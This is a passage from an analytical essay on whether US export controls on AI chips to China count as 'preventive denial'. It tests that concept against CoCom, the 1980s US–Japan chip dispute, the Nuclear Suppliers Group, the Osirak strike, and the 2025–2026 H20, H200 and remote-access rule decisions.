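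The model fits two nuclear powers better if "war" means a contest fought with embargoes and tariffs, a reading Liu and Wen allow. Such a contest costs far less than a nuclear exchange, and when war costs less, a smaller shift in power can prevent a bargain. If c is 0.02 instead of 0.1, a fall in p from 0.7 to 0.62 is enough to rule out a deal. Two states that would never go to war militarily over a change of that size might still start an economic conflict over it, although in an economic conflict, too, the loser seldom loses the whole prize permanently.

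## How preventive denial differs from coercion, protectionism and arms control

A government may withhold goods from a rival to prevent a power shift, but it may also do so to force a concession, help its own companies or keep one type of weapon from spreading. Because the export rules can look identical in each case, a policy should be called preventive only if it meets conditions that anyone can check against the record.

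### Five conditions

A policy of withholding goods or technology counts as preventive denial if:

1. the acting state is ahead of its target in the capability at issue;
2. its government expects that lead to shrink if it does nothing;
3. the policy withholds a source of future power, such as machine tools or technical know-how;
4. no change in the target's behaviour would end it;
5. the acting state accepts a cost to itself, usually in lost exports.

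The best evidence for the first two is what officials wrote before the decision, because a government that has already imposed a ban tends to describe it in whatever terms win the most support. The list of controlled goods settles the third. For the fourth, one can search laws, speeches and negotiating offers for any step that would persuade the government that imposed the measure to lift it.

The fourth condition follows from the commitment problem, because a target's good conduct today does not bind it later. The reason for denial would disappear if the target gave up the capability or stopped being a rival. A measure does not meet the condition if the acting state would lift it for something less, such as a promise of peaceful use or a withdrawal from disputed territory.

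The fifth condition helps explain why governments fear a power shift more often than they attempt denial. Kim (2022), in *Compound Containment*, argues that a leading power adds trade restrictions to its military containment of a challenger when they would hurt the challenger more than the leading power, which depends on how easily each side can find other trading partners. The United States restricted trade with Japan in 1939–41 and with the Soviet Union in 1947–50, but Britain largely left its trade with Germany alone before 1914, even while strengthening its military position against Germany. The lack of an embargo is therefore poor evidence that a government did not fear a power shift.

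### Telling it apart from similar policies

Preemption is a response to an attack that a government believes is imminent. Levy, in *Preventive War*, adds that the preemptor wants the advantage of moving first. Preemption differs from prevention in how soon the feared event is expected. Mobilised armies and warnings measured in days suggest preemption rather than prevention, which rests on forecasts measured in years. Who moves first does not always show which motive is at work. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

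Coercive sanctions come with a demand, and if the target meets it, the sender lifts them, or should. Peace Science Digest quotes the peace scholar David Cortright's advice that sanctions work only when the sender offers to lift them in return for a settlement. That advice is sensible for coercion but doesn't suit the sanctions in McCormack and Pascoe's model, because lifting them would give the target the strength the sender had been withholding. One can tell the two apart by checking whether the sender stated a demand and what it did when the target complied.

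Preventive denial also differs from coercion in what it restricts. Coercion works best on whatever the target can least stand to lose now, such as oil revenue or bank deposits, while denial concentrates on what the target needs to grow stronger.

Protectionist governments usually restrict imports, which gives domestic firms more customers, while an export ban takes customers away from them. Protection is the more likely motive if the affected industry lobbied for the measure, and denial is more likely if it lobbied against it. But an export ban can also help domestic companies that buy the same product and would otherwise compete with foreigners for it. In that case, the question is whether the government would drop the ban once those buyers had enough.

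Denying a country a specific weapon is narrower than preventive denial. A government that blocks the sale of missile parts or uranium centrifuges may accept the buyer becoming rich and powerful in other ways. Such controls usually apply to friendly countries too, and the weapon determines which items they cover. If the list of controlled items keeps growing to include things that make the target's whole economy more capable, the weapon is no longer the main concern.

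Preventive denial is harder to distinguish from arms control when the technology is general-purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, argues for treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. It models its approach on the groups of countries that restrict the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and presents chip controls partly as a way to limit "rogue actors". If that were their only purpose, the controls would depend on whether a buyer could keep the chips secure, and would not tighten because a buyer with good security was catching up.

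Denial by treaty applies to states that have agreed to go without, and the treaty sets out how they can obtain supplies. An observer can check whether a state signed and whether passing an inspection reopens trade.

Four cases show how the conditions work. CoCom was the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. In the US–Japan dispute of 1986–87, Washington put tariffs on Japanese goods because of Japan's trade in chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of countries that restrict exports of nuclear materials and equipment. Osirak was an Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981.

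| Condition | CoCom | US–Japan dispute | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Osirak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting state ahead | Yes, in technology | Only in some types of chip | Yes, for members with nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Expects lead to shrink | Yes | Yes | Yes, if weapons spread | Yes |
| Targets source of future power | Increasingly from the 1970s | No | Yes | Yes, by bombing it |
| No change in behaviour would end it | Yes for the core list | No | No | Yes |
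| Accepts a cost | Yes | Some, but chipmakers gained | Yes, lost sales | Yes |

### CoCom, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls consisted of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on technologies that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. The members never signed a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), the allies accepted the aim of denying the Soviet Union key military technology, some of them reluctantly.

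CoCom satisfies the fourth condition better than most embargoes. Its members kept the core list through the détente of the 1970s, although they also asked for thousands of exceptions a year. They disbanded CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, covers particular goods without targeting any country or bloc, and leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned.

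The list of controlled exports grew over time. At first it covered mostly products, which made it fairly easy to separate military buyers from civilian ones. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department, argued that the United States should protect the know-how needed to design and make products. The department then listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology. Almost any such area has civilian uses, so the line between strategic and ordinary trade became hard to draw. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on computers for commercial use, because using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced technology.

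Domestic politics also pushed toward stricter controls. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks built at a plant with Western equipment, members of Congress demanded to know who had approved the sale. Officials learned that refusing a licence was safer than granting one. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on export controls on personal computers that anyone in the West could buy in a shop.

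Washington also used the controls for purposes its allies had not agreed to. To influence Soviet behaviour, President Carter restricted exports of oil and gas equipment that CoCom permitted, and State Department officials sometimes favoured easing controls to win arms control agreements. Companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy. The allies objected that the United States was turning a security embargo into a political instrument, which is roughly the distinction between denial and coercion. Both policies ran through the same licensing system, so no single label fits American trade policy in those years.

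The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology, some sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German firms helped to build the most advanced Soviet semiconductor plant. In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, estimated that intelligence operations accounted for about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. This figure is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because it covers only the technology the Soviets obtained. A high share for spies could also mean that the controls had closed many of the legal routes.

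Estimates of what CoCom achieved differ. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that the lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates may measure different things, and both come from officials with a stake in the controls. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of the subject, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

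Problems in the target's own economy make an embargo's effect harder to isolate. Soviet managers had production quotas to meet, and a new process could make them miss one. In one case Hanson described, managers of a chemical plant made its British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. A country that struggled to use stolen technology would have lagged behind even if far more of it had got past the embargo.

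The allies' worst quarrel was over a pipeline that European governments were building with the Soviet Union. When the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan imposed sanctions, then extended them to foreign companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, his closest ally in Europe, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions in November 1982. The sanctions were coercive because Reagan imposed them in response to a particular act and could lift them without ending CoCom.

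Leakage and mistrust among the allies made each other worse. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine refused Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. It and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg then sold the Soviets equipment used to make quieter submarine propellers, and American analysts discovered this in 1987. French officials defended their own sales partly by arguing that CoCom did not work very well.

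Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history. Controls start small and then expand, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. Some embargoed technology gets through, and China is better than the Soviet Union at using what it gets. The controls also strain alliances, especially when Washington applies its rules to foreign companies. Lind and Mastanduno expect this strain to be worse now, because the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They therefore advise against a formal new CoCom, which would force those countries to choose sides.

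These lessons rest mostly on one case, and CoCom survived for 45 years despite its quarrels. Lind and Mastanduno's account of the costs is stronger than their case that CoCom failed, which depends on what its aim was. It failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but it may well have succeeded if the aim was only to delay Soviet progress.

Some of the harm from past export controls appeared only later, and fell on the United States. After Washington tightened restrictions on satellite technology, the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, as foreign firms designed American parts out of their products. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to advanced AI, similarly argues that the possibility of losing access to earlier strategic technologies led allies as well as rivals to build their own.

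### Japan, the nuclear suppliers and Osirak

In the mid-1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips, and American officials were genuinely worried about the armed forces' dependence on foreign suppliers. In September 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to help foreign firms sell more in Japan. A confidential side letter recorded an American expectation that foreign firms would reach about 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 Reagan decided that Japan had not complied and imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of its goods, including computers, televisions and power tools.

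This was protection backed by coercion. The United States withheld no technology from Japan, and it had already lost the lead in the chips most at issue. Reagan removed some of the tariffs later that year when Japanese prices in other countries rose. American computer makers bore most of the costs because they paid more for memory, while American chipmakers gained.

The United States came closest to preventive denial against Japan in March 1987, when Fujitsu abandoned its purchase of the American chipmaker Fairchild after officials in Washington objected. Blocking a takeover keeps know-how from a competitor, but this was a single deal with an ally. *US Economic Statecraft and Great Power Competition* explains American policy by how officials perceived a rival's economic capability and the security challenge it posed. In the article's terms, Washington competed openly with Japan but did not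 try to contain it. Fear of losing an industrial lead is therefore not enough to produce preventive denial.

Suppliers of nuclear technology combined denial with a treaty. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to states that accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that material stays in peaceful use. India was outside the treaty when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common rules about what to sell and to whom.

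Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that accepts safeguards can buy reactors and fuel, whatever the supplier thinks of its long-term strength. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar arrangement that would let countries import AI chips if they passed inspection. He contrasts this with the chip controls of the time, which gave China no such path. He also concedes that critics could call his scheme unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, because it divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not.

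That objection has some force. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and its rules help preserve their lead. In 2008 the suppliers also exempted India, which had not joined the treaty, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it. The group's rules apply less evenly in practice than on paper, but they still differ from preventive denial because a buyer can take steps to meet them.

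Israel refused to rely on that kind of assurance about Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel expected it to use the French-built reactor to make a bomb, and destroyed the reactor in June 1981 before it began operating. Israel was ahead, feared losing its advantage and struck at the source of the future threat. No Iraqi promise would have been enough. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States briefly delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. The strike meets all five conditions in substance, but it was preventive action rather than denial because Israel used force instead of withholding something.

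Levy treats Osirak as a limited preventive strike and points out that the value of such a strike depends on how soon the target can rebuild. Iraq then pursued a larger, secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. Likewise, the value of an embargo depends on how soon the target can make the goods itself.

### When a government trades denial away

When the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales in 2025, it also allowed sales of American chip-design software to China again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that using controls as bargaining tools compromises the goal of limiting a rival's military capabilities.

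In such episodes, each measure has to be judged separately in each period. If a restriction met all five conditions one year and the government offered it in negotiations the next, it was preventive denial until the offer and a bargaining chip afterwards. Other restrictions keep their classification if the government refuses to discuss them.

It is harder to tell whether the government intended from the start to trade the controls for concessions. If officials recorded a fear of losing their lead before talks began, and asked for nothing in return for lifting the measure, it probably began as denial. If the measure appeared in the middle of a trade dispute and was dropped a few months later, it looks more like leverage. The 2025 restrictions are hard to classify this way because they came during a tariff war, but the administration had been seeking tougher chip controls since at least February.

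Governments sometimes relax controls without asking for anything in return. A government that releases an old product once it has a better one can still preserve its lead. Exceptions granted because an exporter lobbied for them weaken denial but do not turn it into coercion. *The American Way of Economic Warfare*, a conference paper on Cold War trade policy, argues that Washington tried to increase its power relative to the Soviet Union through positive initiatives as well as restrictions. If so, a sale may serve the same aim as a ban, as long as the seller gains more from it than the buyer.

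The form of compensation also matters, because a declining state can rely on what it already holds but not on a promise of later restraint. Access to minerals falls between the two, because China provides it immediately but can withdraw it by changing its licensing rules.

### Whether "preventive" is the right word

Levy limited his definition of preventive war to military responses because broader definitions, such as one that includes action against a loss of status, group too many different things together and make causes harder to identify. Calling an embargo "preventive" could repeat that mistake. The word also carries the alarm associated with war, and may suggest that a government that restricts exports is moving toward an attack.

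Levy lists covert action, arms build-ups, alliances, other forms of containment and economic renewal as alternative ways to forestall decline, and says that they have the same aim as preventive war. Preventive denial can be added to that list without changing his definition of war. The term also remains narrow, because its conditions exclude building more weapons or spending more on research, which strengthen a state without withholding anything from its rival.

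Studying trade restrictions alongside force is not new either. Mastanduno recalls in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* that in 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman wanted a modern version of Machiavelli's *The Prince* to have long sections on quotas, exchange controls and other instruments of economic warfare.

The objection does hold against applying conclusions about preventive war to export controls just because both are called preventive. Levy's hypotheses concern wars, and some may not hold for embargoes. For example, he thinks it plausible that democracies are slower than other states to adopt preventive war, partly because their voters may find it immoral. Export bans face much less moral resistance. In the Cold War and the 2020s, members of Congress attacked presidents for restricting exports too little.

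## Whether the controls fit the preventive reading

The chip controls fairly clearly meet two of the five conditions for preventive denial. They withhold a source of future power, and they impose a cost on the United States. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. Nvidia also warned that that spring's restrictions would force it to write off $5.5 billion, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, a Slovak news report.

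The other three conditions depend on what American officials believe and want. The preventive reading also makes a claim about why they chose controls over a deal. Stated in full, it has five premises:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. American officials expect the lead to shrink unless they act.
3. They fear what China would do if it drew level or moved ahead.
4. They want to preserve the gap, and would not give up the controls for a concession.
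5. They chose controls over a bargain because they did not trust a bargain to last.

### A lead that officials expected to lose

Few people dispute the first premise for hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, calls the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and in "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The lead in models is narrower. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American chatbot's advantage over the best Chinese one, on a public ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, so it probably understates differences on hard tasks.

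The most useful evidence for the second premise comes from before October 2022, when officials did not yet have a ban to defend. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead in chipmaking and working with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of lithography machines. That September Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States and Europe should deny China the most advanced technology "so that they can't catch up" in areas such as semiconductors.

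Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went further three weeks before the first large rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology conference, he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The sliding scale had allowed sales of older chips as newer ones appeared, but the new aim had no obvious stopping point. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, a milder aim than the one he stated in 2022.

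After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had for decades treated China as an imitator a few steps behind and assumed that the American lead would last. He had a record to justify by then, but his account agrees with what officials said in 2021 and 2022.

The 2022 speech also supports a rival explanation, that the controls are part of an industrial policy. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* noted at the time that protecting technology was only one of the speech's four themes, which also included investment in research and the training of scientists. Sullivan praised the CHIPS Act, a law subsidising American chip factories, as a larger investment than the Manhattan Project in real terms. Industrial policy explains these subsidies and the January 2026 condition that exports to China must not reduce supply to American customers, but it explains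 the bans poorly, because American makers of chips and chipmaking machines lost customers and lobbied against them.

### What officials said they feared

BIS gave military and human-rights reasons for the October 2022 rule. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Washington had already put Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List in 2019 over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Concern about human rights explains those listings but can't explain controls on memory chips and etching machines.

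In spring 2023 two senior officials said the controls had limited aims. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said at Johns Hopkins University that they were not meant to give the United States an economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". A week later, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said at the Brookings Institution that the controls covered "technology that could tilt the military balance" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023). He described them as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest, and rejected China's description of them as a technology blockade.

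The 2022 rule stopped well short of what some influential Americans wanted. In a collection of responses published by Brookings, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued that the United States should decouple its economy from China's.

Yellen's and Sullivan's statements are good evidence against the version of the preventive reading in which Washington wants to hold down the Chinese economy as a whole, but much weaker evidence against a version limited to military power. A technology that could "tilt the military balance" is a source of a power shift in almost exactly Fearon's sense. Yellen also said that the United States would not compromise on security even at an economic cost to itself, which is what the fourth and fifth conditions for preventive denial require.

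The closest alternative to the preventive reading is military denial, the view that Washington wants to keep particular goods from the Chinese armed forces and does not mind if China grows stronger in other ways. Earlier US controls took this approach. In 2015 the United States restricted exports to Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons research, and in 2020 it tightened its rules on sales to military users. The October 2022 rule dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the controlled chips for a shopping app, just as a weapons laboratory did, and the equipment controls covered factories making fairly ordinary memory chips.

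The breadth of the controls fits prevention but doesn't prove it. If American inspectors can't tell which Chinese buyers will share chips with the army, as Kot's account of dual-use technology suggests, a government interested only in weapons would also have to restrict sales to all of them. The two explanations differ over older chips. A government that wants to stay ahead can release a chip once it has something better, but military denial gives no reason to do so, since a chip powerful enough to help design a weapon in 2023 can still do so in 2026.

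### Refusing to bargain

The fourth premise holds up well for the Biden years. The rules of 2022 and 2023 named no step China could take to have them lifted. When Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease the export controls. She told reporters she had refused because the United States does not negotiate over national security.

The fifth premise has much less support. No public record shows that the administration designed a deal, such as chips in return for inspected limits on military AI, and rejected it as unenforceable. The closest evidence is a passage in Sullivan's Brookings speech about the belief that trade would make other countries more responsible. "Economic integration didn't stop China from expanding its military ambitions," he said. He was in effect describing a bargain that had failed, but his complaint was that China's behaviour had not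 improved, whereas a commitment problem can arise even between states with no bad intentions.

Biden's officials kept talking to China while they tightened the controls, and the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Sullivan described the approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict. He thought this could work even with very powerful AI. Someone who expected every bargain to collapse would probably be less hopeful. Sullivan may have seen the controls as what made diplomacy safe, since denying China chips can make a deal possible by reducing the shift in power. But he did not say so, and the simpler conclusion is that the administration never seriously considered negotiating over chips.

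### The sales of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration did use the controls as a bargaining tool. When it let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip". This directly contradicts the fourth premise in the case of the H20, and leverage explains the episode better than prevention does.

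In the H20 deal, China supplied minerals in return. It didn't promise to limit its AI or to use its future strength with restraint, and nobody seems to have asked it to. The deal therefore undermines the claim that Washington would not trade the controls away, but it is little evidence of whether Washington would trust China to keep a promise.

The 15% share of revenue is harder to fit into any theory of statecraft. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. The American government was charging an American company for permission to export. This gave Washington no leverage over Beijing, and a charge of that size would not have kept many chips out of China. The government seems to have been raising money from a licence it had already decided to grant.

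Officials also defended the sales by arguing that China will stay weaker if it depends on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted" to the American system, while withholding its three best chips. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to compete elsewhere. Huang had made the same case for years. In an interview reported by Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he said that the Chinese were "not our enemies" and called the restrictions a mistake that would be "hard to unwind" because they could strengthen Chinese competitors.

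This argument accepts most of the preventive reading. Sacks and Lutnick also believed that the United States was ahead and could lose its lead, but they disagreed with Sullivan about how China would catch up. If Chinese laboratories do it by training larger models on imported chips, selling chips speeds the shift. If China does it by building its own chip industry, selling chips may slow the shift by taking customers and revenue from Huawei. That slowing takes years and depends on Chinese companies being free to keep buying American chips, while imported chips help Chinese laboratories quickly. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the quarter to 26 July 2026.

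The decision to allow the H200 is the hardest to reconcile with the aim of denying chips to China's military, because the Pentagon has linked some of the approved buyers to that military. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, the Commerce Department defended the January rule by saying that it added security requirements before the department would consider an application. Those requirements exclude military users, but it is still difficult to tell military users from civilian ones.

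The H200 sale fits an aim of staying ahead somewhat better. Trump said when he announced it that it would "keep America's lead in AI", and the January rule ties the volume of shipments to what American customers receive. Trump has also said that Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, might be sold to China in two or three years. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. If Washington releases each generation once a better one has replaced it, China will always be able to buy chips, but only older ones, as under the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

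The H200 policy may still be an attempt to preserve a gap with China, though a smaller one than Biden's officials wanted. It may equally be a concession to Nvidia that officials justified afterwards. The licensing record can't settle this, because the same chip would have gone to the same buyers either way. One reason to doubt the first reading is the AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025, within days of allowing the H20 again. In it, the administration called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. If it had worked out a sliding scale for chip exports, it would probably have mentioned it there.

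### The dispute of November 2026

The disagreement inside the administration became public in the autumn of 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to provide computing power to Chinese firms. Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of these chips, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 over possible smuggling and later passed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed denies shipping chips to China illegally.

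On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang had a relationship, of passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied this, and the allegation remains unproven. Huang resigned on 12 November. Observer notes that nobody had accused him or Nvidia of selling restricted technology, which Toshiba's subsidiary did in the 1980s.

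The next day Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list for months. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that Commerce "has the pen". Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid worsening relations with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*.

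The disagreement began before the scandal. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for the most advanced chips, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disagreed over whether a loophole had ever existed.

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November with an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale took this as a sign of the split between agencies. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called the department's effort to distance itself from its own rule unprecedented, UA.News reports. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a tug-of-war between Commerce, which promotes exports, and departments that want a harder line. Asked about his two secretaries, Trump said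 that one did not want to insult China, the other wanted to get "down and dirty", and he "can't say either is wrong or right".

Domestic politics best explains the timing of the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and Morrison Foerster mentions expectations of intense scrutiny from Congress. Politics explains the content less well. The rule is 132 pages, too long to have been drafted in four days, and the demand to restrict Megaspeed was months old. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the rule is meant to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

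Leverage is also a poor explanation for the rule. It was announced just before Trump travelled to Asia and met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so he could have used it as a bargaining chip, but there is no sign that he offered to withdraw it. Bessent returned saying that Washington had curtailed remote access and that the proper restrictions were in place.

Bessent was less clear about the limit on direct sales. On 13 November he said Trump did not want China to have any Nvidia chip above the H100. A week later he called the H200 the most advanced chip allowed and said he expected no change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The two chips have the same TPP, so he may have been thinking of that measure. Or he may have been imprecise about a limit the administration had never explained very well.

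Huang returned on 23 November. Nvidia's board reportedly reinstated him unanimously after input from the US government convinced it that he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, 2026). Trump took credit for bringing him back and said he "did nothing wrong" (Outlook India, *I'm Going To Be A Better CEO*). Lawmakers from both parties objected (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026). Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate on 10 December.

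Huang's lobbying had helped to reopen the Chinese market in 2025, but the sales policy evidently had other supporters, including the president. The administration did not withdraw permission for the H200 during Huang's eleven-day absence, although Nvidia itself stopped shipping the chip. Nor had it withdrawn the November rule by early December, after his return. Eleven days is too short to show much about how far the policy depended on him.

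### Whether a divided government can pursue prevention

Bargaining models treat a state as a single actor with one forecast and one view of what it can accept. By 2026 the American government had at least two forecasts and two views of what it could accept. Lutnick's department gave more weight to exports and good relations with Beijing, while Bessent and the National Security Council worried more about what China could do with the chips. Trump had not chosen between them. If a strategy requires someone to weigh each decision against a common aim, the United States had no preventive strategy for its second-best chips.

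The other controls have been much steadier. Both administrations have barred China from buying the newest Nvidia chips and kept the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the memory controls as part of a trade deal, but those controls were still in force more than a year later. This is better evidence for the fourth premise than any speech, because the administration kept the memory controls while trading away other restrictions.

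CoCom is a useful comparison because its core list survived even though Washington sometimes used the controls as a bargaining tool. A government can restrict some goods for preventive reasons while using controls on others in a dispute. Levy's advice to treat prevention as a contributing motive suits the chip controls well.

The Biden administration's controls were probably preventive denial, aimed mainly at a shift in military power, though the evidence that officials considered and rejected a bargain is weak. Since 2025 the same description has applied to the equipment and memory controls, the ban on the newest chips and probably the remote access rule. It does not apply to the H20, and it applies to the H200 only if one accepts the Trump administration's explanation of the sale. The preventive reading would be in serious doubt if Washington offered to lift the equipment controls or sell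 its newest chips in return for a Chinese concession.

The division is still harmful. Padilla thought the public dispute sent an ambiguous signal to companies, allies and China. A preventive policy needs other countries to cooperate for years, and both they and its targets can see when the government enforcing it is unsure what it wants.

### Why the Netherlands and Japan joined

In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government was restricting ASML's sales to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others and to preserve the country's technological leadership. The last aim resembles the American wish to stay ahead, but it concerns leadership in one industry. The Netherlands is not competing with China for power, and no plausible change in China's AI would move it from a dominant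 position to a weaker one.

American pressure was at least as important. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the first Trump administration had lobbied the Dutch from 2018 to stop ASML's first delivery of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch government let the export licence lapse. In late 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the Netherlands would not simply copy the new American rules. President Biden met the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers in Washington in January 2023, and the three governments reached an understanding by the end of the month.

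The foreign direct product rule gave the United States more leverage over its allies, especially once BIS exempted countries with comparable controls in December 2024. An ally that writes its own restrictions keeps control of the licences, which may be the best option for a government that expects to lose the sales anyway. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American campaign was becoming more "economically motivated". ASML stood to lose customers, but his remark shows that the security argument was contested in the Netherlands, which was enforcing the controls.

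Japan has stronger reasons of its own. It is China's neighbour, the two countries dispute a group of islands, and its security depends on the military balance in East Asia. Its December 2022 National Security Strategy called China "the greatest strategic challenge" Japan had faced. A Japanese government could well fear the terms that a much stronger China would set. But Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister responsible for the 2023 controls, said they were not aimed at any one country and were meant to stop military use of Japanese technology. Tokyo also had reason to be careful. China had disrupted Japan's supply of rare earths during a dispute in 2010, and in 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan went further.

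The controls are therefore better described as American preventive denial with allied help, partly obtained under pressure, than as "allied preventive action." The second phrase implies that all three governments share a forecast and a fear, but the evidence is that only the United States has that forecast and the other two have narrower aims. Japan comes fairly close to sharing the American motive, but the Netherlands does not.

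### Power transition theory and its critics

Some scholars explain the controls through power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed in 1958. It holds that a major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the strongest one. Organski expected the rising state, here China, to start the fight, whereas in the preventive account the declining state, here the United States, acts first, though people often conflate the two.

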